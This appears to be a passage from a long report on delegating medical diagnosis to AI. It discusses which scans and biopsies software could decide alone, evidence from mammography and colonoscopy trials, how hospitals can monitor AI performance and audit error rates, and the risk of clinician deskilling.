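If clinicians would have found eight of the 10 diseased scans without delegation, they need to find eight of the nine that remain to do equally well, which means raising their detection rate from 80% to 89%. If they would have found nine of the 10, they need to find all nine that remain. If they would have found only seven, they need to find seven of the nine. Delegation can therefore help most where clinicians currently miss many diseased scans because they are short of time.

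However, radiologists may not find the missing cases even with extra time. In the pathology experiment, removing a ten-second countdown improved the experts' unaided estimates only modestly. A radiologist who overlooks a faint bleed in two minutes may also overlook it in five. On the other hand, if the radiologists would also have missed the diseased scan that the AI clears, delegation loses nothing and any extra detection is a gain.

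The factor of 2.5 also overstates the gain, because the AI clears the easy scans, which take less time to read. If those 600 scans had been taking one minute each and the other 400 had been taking three and a half, the radiologists would still have five minutes for each difficult scan, but that would be only 1.4 times as long as before. For this reason, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) warn in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* against reporting a cut in the number of cases as an equal cut in workload.

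### Which cases to delegate

Jia and colleagues review earlier proposals that rely mostly on the AI's confidence. In one, the AI decides when it is confident and otherwise leaves the case to a clinician. In another, the AI reports only chest X-rays that it confidently rates as normal. A third, for mammography, has the AI report scans that it confidently rates as normal and warn the radiologist if she passes over a lesion that the AI is confident about. In a retrospective analysis, this third design improved sensitivity by 2.6% and specificity by 1.0% compared with unaided radiologists.

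They argue that confidence alone is not enough, and propose sending each case to the AI alone, to a clinician alone, or to both together. The choice depends on six factors:

- the type of task, including exactly which images and patients the software can handle
- the clinical context, such as symptoms, medical history and other test results
- how critical the decision is
- the AI's confidence
- the AI's known failures
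- clinicians' known failures, where the AI's help may be most useful

Hospitals can delegate image analysis more easily than decisions in intensive care, where a patient's condition changes from hour to hour. But the consequences of an output can differ greatly even within one task. A pathologist still reviews a finding of cancer when the AI reports high confidence, because acting on a wrong one would be very harmful.

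The researchers apply this scheme to COBIx, software that examines biopsies from the large bowel. These biopsies make up about 10% of tissue samples sent to laboratories, and 30–40% of them are normal. COBIx sorts each biopsy into a normal category or one of four abnormal ones, based on whether it shows a tumour or precursor rather than other disease, and whether the case is urgent.

| Biopsy | Who decides |
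|---|---|
| COBIx is confident that it is normal, and the bowel looked normal during endoscopy | The AI alone |
| COBIx is confident that it is normal, but the endoscopy was abnormal | A pathologist |
| COBIx is confident that it is abnormal | A pathologist with the AI's prediction |
| COBIx is not confident | A pathologist, who can ask for the AI's prediction |
| The slide is out of focus or contains other tissue, or the doctor suspects a disease that COBIx can't detect reliably | A pathologist |

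The check in the second row uses the endoscopy report. The doctor who performs the endoscopy sees the bowel with a camera before taking the sample, so her observation comes from different evidence than the AI's. If her report and the AI's result disagree, a pathologist looks at the slide. This provides some of the protection of a second opinion and takes nobody any extra time, because the endoscopy report already exists.

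Its protection is weaker for diseases that leave the bowel looking normal. In microscopic colitis, for example, doctors take biopsies because the camera often shows nothing abnormal, so a normal endoscopy is little reassurance. The last row also depends on what the referring doctor writes on the request form. Graft-versus-host disease, in which transplanted cells attack the patient's body, is too rare for COBIx to have learned, so any transplant patient's case should go to a pathologist. If the form doesn't mention the transplant, the software has no information that would make it refuse the case.

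The confidence threshold also needs to be set carefully. Jia and colleagues give a calibrated score of 0.9 as an example of high confidence, but a hospital that delegated biopsies at that score would get one in ten of them wrong. They don't report how the complete scheme performs, so the design is carefully reasoned but untested.

### Ruling out prostate cancer on MRI

*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar pathway for prostate cancer under European law. A model analyses an MRI scan and the patient's clinical information. If it is highly confident that there is no clinically significant cancer (one serious enough to need attention), its output becomes the final diagnosis. Radiologists read all the other scans, including those the model rates as negative with less confidence.

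An earlier study found that this kind of triage reduced radiologists' workload by 12.5%. That is much less than the 60% of scans cleared in the example above, probably because men who have a prostate MRI have usually already had a suspicious blood test or examination. Delegating normal cases saves the most time in screening, where nearly everyone is healthy.

The EU's AI Act requires that people can override the system, but nobody reads the delegated scans, so Shojaei and colleagues spread oversight across the whole pathway. The scanner operator can send a case to a radiologist if the images are poor, as can a urologist if new information raises suspicion of cancer. Radiologists would also read a random sample of the delegated scans. A missed cancer may have to be reported to the authorities as a serious incident, and if misses cluster under one scanner setting, the hospital may have to stop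 delegating scans made with that setting.

Shojaei and colleagues point out that "human oversight" in the AI Act could mean verifying each output or making sure the system works properly. They favour the second reading for delegated cases, since a radiologist who had to check every scan would save no time. Their argument seems sensible, but it is a legal one without performance data, and it leaves aside the General Data Protection Regulation, whose limits on solely automated decisions matter most where no clinician looks at the case.

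Doctors can often still catch a missed prostate cancer, because many of these cancers grow slowly and a later blood test may prompt a new scan. A patient with a missed brain bleed, however, may deteriorate within hours. A hospital could therefore reasonably delegate prostate scans to the software and keep a radiologist on every head scan, even if the software were equally accurate at both.

### One reader or two in breast screening

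The largest body of trial evidence on using AI to reduce clinicians' reading workload comes from mammography. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram. In Sweden's MASAI trial, software gave every scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, so a human still read every scan.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in the Lancet. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, and excluded 19 from the analysis. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last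 round.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit was below the 20% increase that the researchers had decided in advance to accept, but the trial didn't show that AI-supported reading reduces interval cancers. AI-supported reading did find significantly more of the cancers present. It also cut the number of readings by 44.2%, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review.

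In an earlier Lancet Oncology paper on the first 80,000 women, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues list the cancers found at each level of risk. Their figures give some idea of what would have happened without the single reader. The last column of the table assumes, as they do, that a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour, and counts two readings for each scan with a score of 10.

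| AI risk score | Women screened | Cancers found | Reading time per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 100 hours |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | About 4 hours |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | About half an hour |

If the clinics had delegated the scans with scores from 1 to 7, they would have saved about 610 hours of reading and missed at most six of the 244 cancers found in the AI group. That would have left at least 238, still more than the 203 found by standard double reading in a control group of almost the same size. Under the decision rule, these scans look like good candidates for delegation unless society values one early diagnosis at more than 100 hours of a radiologist's time, which it might well do if those hours couldn't go to other patients.

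The six cancers are probably a minimum, though. The radiologists could see that the software had given these scans a low score. The trial's designers expected the scores to affect how radiologists read, and hoped they would reduce false alarms on low-risk scans and misses on high-risk ones. A radiologist who didn't know the score might have looked harder and found more cancers.

Clinicians use information from outside the image here too. About a quarter of the recalls among women with scores from 1 to 9 were made because the woman had reported a symptom, such as a lump. A clinic that delegated these scans would need to send women with symptoms to a clinician whatever their score.

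Lång and colleagues left the final decision to radiologists, partly to limit false alarms and partly because the legal and ethical status of AI reading scans alone was uncertain. The MASAI trial is therefore good evidence for replacing the second reader of most scans. It would support removing the first reader too only if the radiologist contributed little to the results, which the trial did not test.

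The Spanish AITIC trial came closer to testing delegation. According to a summary from France's Institut national du cancer, it included 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024. Under the AI strategy, scans the software rated low-risk counted as normal without a radiologist reading them. Two radiologists separately read every scan in parallel, as is standard, so the researchers could see what delegation would have missed. The AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%, and AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the strategy also found more cancers.

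The parallel reading tested delegation without making any woman in the trial depend on the AI alone. But two radiologists can miss the same cancer as the AI, and only follow-up over the next few years would reveal that. The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, which the systematic review also covers, compared several kinds of reading on the same scans. AI alone detected 0.98 times as many cancers as standard reading (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04), which met that trial's criterion for being no worse.

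### The economic case for giving each case to one party

Hospitals usually assume that a clinician with AI will be at least as good as either one alone. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), with 227 radiologists who read past chest X-rays. Each radiologist worked under four conditions, with or without the AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The researchers compared the answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

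The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, while seeing the clinical history did. The predictions made participants more accurate when the AI's confidence was very high and less accurate when its confidence was low.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgment, and they treated the two as independent even though both came partly from the same image. For example, a radiologist who starts with even odds may see a faint shadow and put the chance of pneumonia at 70%. The AI's prediction is also 70%. If that prediction came from separate evidence, the combined probability would be about 84%. If it came from the same shadow, the radiologist has learned nothing new and should stay at 70%.

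In the researchers' model, a radiologist who gives the AI too little weight but makes no other mistake still benefits from its help, though less than she could. Counting the same evidence twice is more damaging, because it can make her do worse with the AI than she would alone.

They then calculated who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction and the cost of a radiologist's time. For most cases, the best choice was the AI alone or the radiologist alone; it was rarely the radiologist with the AI's help. A hospital that followed this result would give radiologists the cases in which the clinical history adds most, without showing them the AI's answer.

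A radiologist can give too little weight to a good AI across hundreds of cases and still follow it in some of the cases where it is wrong. The underweighting is therefore compatible with the mammography experiments, in which radiologists followed planted errors. Both findings suggest that radiologists can't reliably tell when to trust the AI.

The result depends on these mistakes persisting. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that many more cases should go to radiologists with AI help if the radiologists correctly combined the AI's predictions with their own evidence, which training might achieve. The AI was also an image classifier with no access to the clinical history. A newer system that reads the patient's record would reduce the radiologist's advantage and rely on more of the same evidence as she does.

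*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) shows how a penalty for using a radiologist's time affects the division of work. Its policy assigns each case to the AI, an unaided radiologist or a radiologist with AI, and incurs the penalty each time it uses a radiologist. Answers are scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores for stated probabilities closer to the truth. With no penalty, the policy involved a radiologist in 78.5% of assessments for abnormalities around the heart and scored 0.768. With a penalty of 0.05, it never involved one and scored the same. For airspace opacity, a clouding of the lung that can indicate pneumonia, it still sent 7.7% of cases to a radiologist at that penalty. The right amount of human involvement can therefore differ between two findings on the same X-ray.

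Hospitals should be careful about treating high agreement between clinicians and AI as evidence for delegation, because the effect of delegating depends on who is right when they disagree. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines how radiologists in a working hospital system used software that detects pulmonary embolism. The radiologists agreed with 97% of its negative results, so they would diagnose a clot in about 30 of every 1,000 scans it marked negative. Delegating those 1,000 scans to the software would miss 15 patients with a potentially fatal condition if half of the radiologists' diagnoses were right, but would spare 30 people needless treatment if none were.

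When radiologists had overridden the AI to diagnose a clot, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans done within 30 days. Some of the original diagnoses may have been false alarms, but treatment can also dissolve a clot within that time. The hospital would need an independent review of the original images before delegating these scans to the AI.

Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the experiment with Agarwal, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argue more broadly for clearly separate roles. In Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* (2025), Rajpurkar describes radiologists as stuck "between distrust and dependence" when they and the AI work on everything together. He and Topol are cautious about how soon the roles can change. In a press release from the radiology society RSNA, Rajpurkar says that a system able to handle as wide a range of tasks as a senior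 trainee would change the discussion, but "we're not there yet".

### Screening where no doctor is present

Some diagnostic AI already works without a clinician's review. The FDA authorised the first autonomous system for diabetic retinopathy, IDx-DR, in 2018, and has since cleared competitors. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness, and patients often don't notice it until treatment is less effective. A trained operator photographs the eyes in an ordinary clinic, and the software returns an instruction either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to repeat the test in a year. If the software can't read the images, a specialist needs to examine the patient.

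This case suits delegation because the question is narrow and the photographs contain most of the evidence needed to answer it. A specialist examines patients with positive results, so only negative results are final, and patients who receive one return a year later. However, a negative result does not show whether a patient has other eye diseases, so someone who takes it to mean their eyes are healthy could delay an examination for glaucoma.

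Autonomous screening can help most where specialists are scarce. If nobody would otherwise examine the patient, the alternative in the decision rule is no examination, rather than a careful specialist with AI. Suppose 20 of 1,000 people have tuberculosis and the software finds 16. It misses four, but without it all 20 might go undiagnosed until they were sicker and had infected others.

*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes such programmes in sub-Saharan Africa. In Tanzania, software called CAD4TB looks for signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays and can work in remote places without internet access or a trained reader. In an early study there, published in 2014, it had an area under the curve of 0.84, meaning it ranked a random patient with tuberculosis above a random person without the disease 84% of the time. Zambian clinics have used AI to screen for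 retinopathy and tuberculosis. In Ghana, mobile phone services let patients describe their symptoms to a chatbot, and its answer may determine whether they go to a clinic.

Brown and Yamoah object that patients may not know that software made the decision, may get no explanation they can understand, and have no formal way to ask for a human opinion. They do not object to the accuracy of these systems. They propose that no system produce a result that is "final and unreviewable". Before buying a system, a health service should ask whether a patient or clinician can stop an output from taking effect until a human has reviewed it.

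Their paper is conceptual. They didn't interview patients, and they infer some of what patients experience from the fact that published studies don't mention it. But the chatbot in Ghana illustrates the problem well, because a patient who accepts advice to stay at home may never meet anyone who could correct it.

Brown and Yamoah want human review to be available on request, which takes much less time than reviewing everything and could make a human override possible even where there are no staff to spare. If patients or health workers questioned 5% of 1,000 X-rays, a radiologist in another city could read those 50 in under two hours, at two minutes each. A clinic without a reliable internet connection could send them at the end of the day. If a clinician had to approve every result, the reading would take more than 33 hours, and in many places that requirement would end the screening.

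Reviewing cases only when patients ask would still miss the patients at greatest risk. A positive tuberculosis screen leads to further tests, which will often expose a false alarm, but a patient with a false negative goes home and has no reason to ask for a review if they trust the result. The health worker who hears the patient's cough or learns that a relative has tuberculosis therefore needs to be able to override the AI. She can see that a negative result doesn't fit the patient even if she can't read an X-ray.

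### Responsibilities that doctors can't hand over

The physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman oppose a different kind of delegation, in which AI decides what to do about a diagnosis. In a 2026 commentary in Annals of Internal Medicine, they accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). But they argue that deciding what to do next has no single correct answer. It depends on which risks a particular patient should accept, and patients often differ from the people in clinical trials. A doctor who departs from the standard recommendation for good reasons has to answer for the result.

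They say the doctor's lasting role is "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty". Someone who will answer for a decision, and who expects to see the patient again, weighs the options differently from a system that has nothing to lose. Better diagnostic accuracy would not change this, because the AI would still have nothing at stake.

This argument is strongest for decisions about treatment. An older man with a small prostate cancer might choose surgery or regular monitoring, depending on his health and which side effects he could accept. He can't make that choice on the basis of an accuracy figure. Whether a head scan shows blood is a different sort of question, and Parsons and Rodman's position seems compatible with letting software answer it if a doctor then decides what to do.

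When software issues a report of "no acute haemorrhage", the emergency physician may send the patient home. She is responsible for that decision, but it rests partly on a report that no human has examined. She should at least know that no radiologist read the scan, so that she can ask for one to read it if the patient's symptoms worry her. Whoever sets the threshold for calling a scan clearly normal also decides what risk is acceptable for every patient, for example that one missed bleed in 2,000 is tolerable.

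Having a stake in the outcome doesn't always improve a doctor's judgment either. In the thyroid example, fear of a lawsuit could push the endocrinologist to order biopsies she believed were unnecessary.

Jia and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion about accountability. They worry that clinicians become "liability sinks", who take the blame for AI errors they could not realistically have detected. Letting the AI decide alone would spare them this, although the blame could instead fall on clinicians at the software company who audit the delegated cases.

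Parsons and Rodman's own standard brings these views closer together. They write that a doctor's ownership of a decision "is real only when the clinician still reasons about the decision". A radiologist who signs 60 drafts at half a minute each can't reason about many of them, so her signature provides little of the accountability they want to preserve. If a hospital won't give her time to examine the clearly normal scans, it would be more honest to delegate them openly to the AI, name the person responsible for the threshold, and tell the doctors who rely on the reports.

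## Monitoring the system and keeping clinicians' skills

Somebody has to monitor how the software performs across all of its patients, even if a radiologist reads every scan. Each radiologist sees only her own share of the output, one case at a time. Even a careful radiologist may not notice that the software is slowly getting worse, fails in one group of patients, or makes a dangerous mistake once in several thousand scans.

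### What single cases cannot reveal

Suppose the software's error rate doubles from 2% to 4%. A radiologist who reviews 200 of its outputs a month and catches half of the errors will correct an average of two a month before the change and four after it. But even at the old error rate, she would make four or more corrections in about one month in seven by chance. Twenty radiologists with the same workload would go from a total of about 40 corrections a month to 80, which is hard to overlook if somebody adds them up. Participants in the heart-sound experiment mostly failed to notice a much steeper decline in performance.

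This kind of drift can happen even if nobody changes the software. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, says drift can result from changes in patients, clinical practice, devices, coding systems, disease prevalence or the data that other systems supply. *From Algorithm to Bedside* gives the example of models built before the COVID-19 pandemic, which performed unpredictably during it.

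A failure in one group of patients can almost disappear in the overall figures. If the error rate rises from 1% to 10% among 5% of patients and stays at 1% among the rest, the overall rate rises only to 1.45%. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system may stay accurate overall while it deteriorates in one hospital, patient group or generation of devices. The Regulatory Review describes an algorithm for finding pneumonia on X-rays that worked well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed at others, because it had learned features of the original hospital's surroundings. A doctor at one of the other hospitals would have seen some wrong answers but would have had no indication of what they had in common.

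Suppose the software makes a particular mistake once in 5,000 scans. The radiologist, who reads 2,400 scans a year, will meet it about once every two years and may well attribute it to chance. Her department of 20 will meet it about ten times a year. If they report the cases they catch to the same person, that person might notice that they all came from one scanner.

### What a hospital can track

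Accuracy is the obvious measure to track, but it can take a long time to find out whether the software was right. *Validation is not enough*, a 2026 study of how clinical AI degrades after deployment, notes that hospitals typically get confirmed sepsis diagnoses days to weeks after a sepsis model raises an alert. In breast screening, a missed cancer may take two years to appear.

A hospital can monitor signals that don't depend on the final diagnosis, such as missing data, late data, the spread of risk scores and the number of alerts. If the share of head scans that the software calls suspicious drops from 12% to 7% in the week a new scanner arrives, the hospital should find out why. The drop doesn't prove the software is wrong, since the patients may have changed too.

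| What to track | How soon the hospital knows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs, spread of scores, number of alerts | Immediately | Errors that leave the totals unchanged |
| Agreement and override rates | The same day | Errors that the clinician overlooks or also makes |
| Later diagnoses, readmissions and deaths, by patient group | Days to years | Disease that nobody looked for after a negative result |
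| Random audits | Once an independent reader has checked the cases | Very rare errors, and errors in small groups |

Outcome data can make a system look better than it is. If the software misses a small bleed, the patient may recover at home or go to another hospital, and the first hospital will then count the negative result as correct. False alarms are easier to find because they usually lead to another test.

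Breaking the figures down by age, sex, ethnicity, scanner and ward helps reveal local failures, but it also produces false alarms. A hospital that tests 20 groups every month at the usual 5% significance level will get one alarm a month, on average, when nothing is wrong. The hospital therefore has to decide in advance which changes call for a closer look and which are serious enough to justify suspending the system. There is no agreed standard for this. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, lists two open questions: which measurements should trigger action, and how to audit small groups when confirmed diagnoses are late or scarce.

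Software updates need particular attention because good results from the old version may not apply to the new one. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that hospitals decide in advance what criteria an update must meet, record which version is in use and remain able to go back to the previous one.

### How many cases to audit

In a random audit, an independent reader checks a sample of the AI's outputs. If the AI's true error rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen cases contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

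(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, the solution is roughly

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A larger audit that finds no errors puts a lower ceiling on the possible error rate, but it never proves that the rate is zero.

| Cases checked, all correct | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Reading time at two minutes a case |
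|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 2 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 10 hours |
| 600 | 0.5% | 20 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 hours |

If the reader finds one error in 600 cases, the upper bound rises to about 0.8%. To get it back down to 0.5%, she has to check about 350 more cases without finding another error.

The calculation also assumes that she recognises every error. If she misses half of them, 600 apparently clean cases lower the bound only to 1%. She should therefore read the cases without seeing the AI's answer, because it might anchor her judgement. The sample also has to be random. Cases that clinicians questioned or patients complained about are worth investigating, but they can't be used to estimate the error rate among the cases nobody questioned.

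Auditing the error rate in a small group of patients requires a larger sample. If a group makes up 5% of patients, a random sample of 600 will include about 30 of them. Even if those 30 cases contain no errors, the upper bound on the group's error rate is about 10%. To bound that rate at 0.5%, a hospital needs 600 error-free cases from that group alone.

An audit also needs to gather its cases within a reasonable time. At 50 cases a month, an audit of 600 takes a year. If the supplier updates the software at the start of the tenth month, only the last 150 cases test the current version, and their upper bound is 2%. An audit of this size is a good check on a stable system but is slow to detect a sudden fault. For sudden faults, a hospital would do better to watch the inputs and alerts.

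### An accurate AI or an inattentive reviewer?

An agreement rate is as ambiguous as a count of overrides. A radiologist who agrees with 98% of the software's outputs may be correcting every error if the software is wrong on 2% of scans, but only one error in five if it is wrong on 10%.

A hospital can tell these cases apart by attaching incorrect drafts to old scans with a confirmed diagnosis and mixing them into her worklist. At two a month, she would review 24 a year. If she normally catches 90% of errors, she should catch about 22 of them, and if she catches 20%, about five. A sample of 24 is too small to rank her against her colleagues, but large enough to distinguish careful review from almost none. At two minutes each, the test scans would take her 48 minutes a year.

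The software has to stop the planted reports before they reach a patient's record. The best errors to plant are probably real AI errors from the hospital's audits, because invented ones may be easier to spot. Clinicians should know that the hospital runs these tests, but not which cases are tests. They may pay more attention as a result, which would be a benefit as long as the tests continue.

The hospital can also withhold the AI's answer on a random sample of cases until the radiologist has recorded her own. Suppose she agrees with the AI on 98% of cases when she sees its answer first and on 90% when she doesn't. Seeing the answer evidently changes what she writes, possibly for the better. An independent reader can check this by examining the 50 disagreements in a sample of 500 withheld cases. If the AI was right in 45 of them, she has good reason to follow it. If it was right in only 20,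 she has probably been giving up correct answers.

This test misses cases in which the clinician and the AI make the same mistake, so it can't replace a random audit. The patient can still benefit from the AI, because the software can show its answer as soon as the clinician has committed to hers. Disagreements between clinicians and the AI can be useful even without a formal test. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes an NHS trust that studied them while introducing software to detect fractures, and used what it learned to write a checklist for later AI projects.

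### How much monitoring hospitals do

Published evidence suggests that many hospitals do little of this. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch.

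The finding doesn't fully support Yesil's conclusion that human oversight vanishes once the software goes live. A hospital may have had a monitoring committee that the researchers didn't mention, especially if their paper was mainly about accuracy. There were also only 12 studies. Even if they were a random sample of deployments, finding no mechanism for continuing oversight in any of them would be compatible with as many as 22% of deployments having one. Still, if continuing oversight were routine, at least one of the studies would probably have described it. *From Algorithm to Bedside* likewise states that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, and that hospitals seldom have funding for it.

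Testing before launch is more common. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* reports on interviews with 27 American health-care leaders in May and June 2026. Of the organisations that had deployed AI from outside suppliers, 92% had evaluated it, but only 44% of leaders said they had a dedicated environment for testing. Some leaders used "validation" to mean checking that a workflow ran properly, while others also included tracking accuracy, bias and drift over time.

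Large hospital systems are finding it hard to keep up with this work. According to TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management*, Mount Sinai in New York has more than 100 AI applications in use, and an independent laboratory tests the riskier ones and monitors them afterwards. Inova Health in Virginia has about 70 AI features and adds 12 or more a month. Many of these tools are probably administrative and need much less scrutiny, but auditing 600 cases for each of 12 new features would take readers 240 hours a month.

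### Price's case for relying less on clinicians

The legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II criticises medicine's reliance on a human in the loop and would put more effort into testing and less into individual review. He argues that most clinicians lack the expertise and time to evaluate medical AI, according to The Regulatory Review. National regulators leave much of the responsibility for safe use to hospitals, and hospitals without enough support staff pass it on to their clinicians. The final check therefore falls to the people with the least time to do it, and the problem is worst in poorly funded hospitals.

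For the near term, he proposes that regulators and hospitals give clinicians clear, limited roles, with training and continuing support. A hospital might, for example, ask a nurse to confirm that the software has the right patient and a readable image, but not to repeat the diagnosis. In the longer term, he wants the FDA and medical organisations to test AI as an independent tool, with minimal clinician oversight and in settings with little medical expertise. Experts would then audit random samples to check that it still works as intended. He hopes that such systems would cost less and extend care to places that now lack it.

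This proposal is useful even to hospitals that keep a clinician on every case. A hospital needs to know a system's error rate without specialists to decide how much review is worth paying for, and nobody knows that rate if developers test the system only together with attentive specialists.

The main objection is that the testing Price wants hardly exists yet. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* describes a study of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by early December 2025. The researchers could link only 34 to registered prospective trials, and found only three that had been evaluated for outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or readmission. Radiology devices made up 78% of the total, but only 1% of them had a link to a prospective trial. This is a reason to do the testing before reducing clinicians' role, and Price could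 readily agree.

A harder problem is that the pneumonia algorithm in his own example passed at one hospital and failed at others, so a national test can't guarantee that a system will work everywhere. Each hospital still has to check it locally, and the small hospitals that would gain most from needing fewer specialists are also the least able to do so. They could perhaps share an audit team, as they might share the advisory bodies that can suspend a system.

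Spot checks also come too late for some patients. If the software makes ten errors in 1,000 cases and the hospital audits 50 of those cases, it will probably find one error or none. A clinician who caught half of the errors would protect five patients immediately, though she might harm others by wrongly changing correct outputs. Price's approach is therefore most convincing for the kinds of case that a hospital could reasonably delegate to the software anyway.

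### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Monitoring the software is not enough if the clinicians who oversee it are losing the ability to work without it. The best-known evidence of this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

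Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. After that, the system switched on automatically on some days and off on others. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the system was introduced with 648 examinations done without AI in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to allow time for doctors to get used to the system.

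The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of the original rate. Most of the 19 doctors, who had an average of 27.6 years' experience, had a lower rate in the second period.

The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop. Sánchez mentions general trends over time, the season and changes in the patients. The patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, who have more adenomas. The association remained after adjusting for age and sex, with an odds ratio of 0.69, compared with 0.73 from the raw figures. But the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who did not use AI over the same months.

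The harm to patients is uncertain too. The doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination in both periods (0.062 and 0.063). They may mainly have missed lower-risk adenomas, but there were too few advanced ones to be sure.

If the AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have got used to waiting for the software's marks and searched less actively on days without them, much as the mammography readers looked less closely where the software had marked nothing. "Deskilling" may not be quite the right word for this, since doctors with decades of experience seem unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like in three months. They could probably change a search habit faster than they could relearn a lost skill.

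According to a media release on Scimex, Omer Ahmad of University College London called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. The release adds that the results may not apply to less experienced doctors. A Norwegian trial has since included them. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. (A polyp is any growth on the lining of the bowel, including adenomas.)

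| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group found significantly fewer polyps after the AI's removal than before its introduction. The less experienced doctors' overall detection rate was higher than at the start, but the difference almost vanished (odds ratio 1.03) after adjusting for which doctor did each examination. The three doctors with the lowest initial rates did 299 of the group's 678 examinations before the AI's introduction but only 56 of the 476 after its removal, which raised the group's average. The AI apparently had no lasting teaching effect, although Pedersen and colleagues had expected one.

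The two studies may be compatible. The confidence interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes a drop of about five percentage points. The Norwegian measure also leaves out polyps under 5 mm, which may be the ones the Polish doctors got worse at detecting. And the AI did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they had less reason to depend on it. Together, the studies justify measuring clinicians' unaided performance, but a hospital can't use them to work out how much decline to expect.

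### What medicine could borrow from aviation

Pilots have had this problem for decades, and Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026) propose in *Flight rules for clinical AI* that medicine copy some of aviation's remedies. They are eye doctors, researchers and three members of Lufthansa's flight safety department. They describe the 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 in San Francisco, in which the pilots relied on an automatic system to control their speed without realising they had set it up wrongly. The aircraft became too slow to stay in the air.

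They suggest that clinicians who use AI do a minimum amount of work without it, as pilots keep up their manual flying on routine flights. The results would provide a baseline for detecting decline in the clinician or the software. If the AI is helpful, patients could be worse off when clinicians work without it. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If a clinic did one colonoscopy in ten without AI, about eight fewer patients in every 1,000 would have an adenoma found. In radiology the harm could be close to zero, because the software can show its answer after the radiologist has recorded hers.

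The choice of cases for unaided practice also matters. Pilots practise manual flying when the weather is good or the workload is low. A radiologist who likewise read only easy scans unaided would keep up her speed but get little practice at finding the faint bleeds that the software is likely to miss.

Ong and colleagues also want hospitals to benchmark clinicians, since nobody can detect a decline without measuring performance. They point out that researchers are much keener to benchmark algorithms than doctors. One exception is the UK's diabetic retinopathy screening programme, which regularly tests the people who grade its images.

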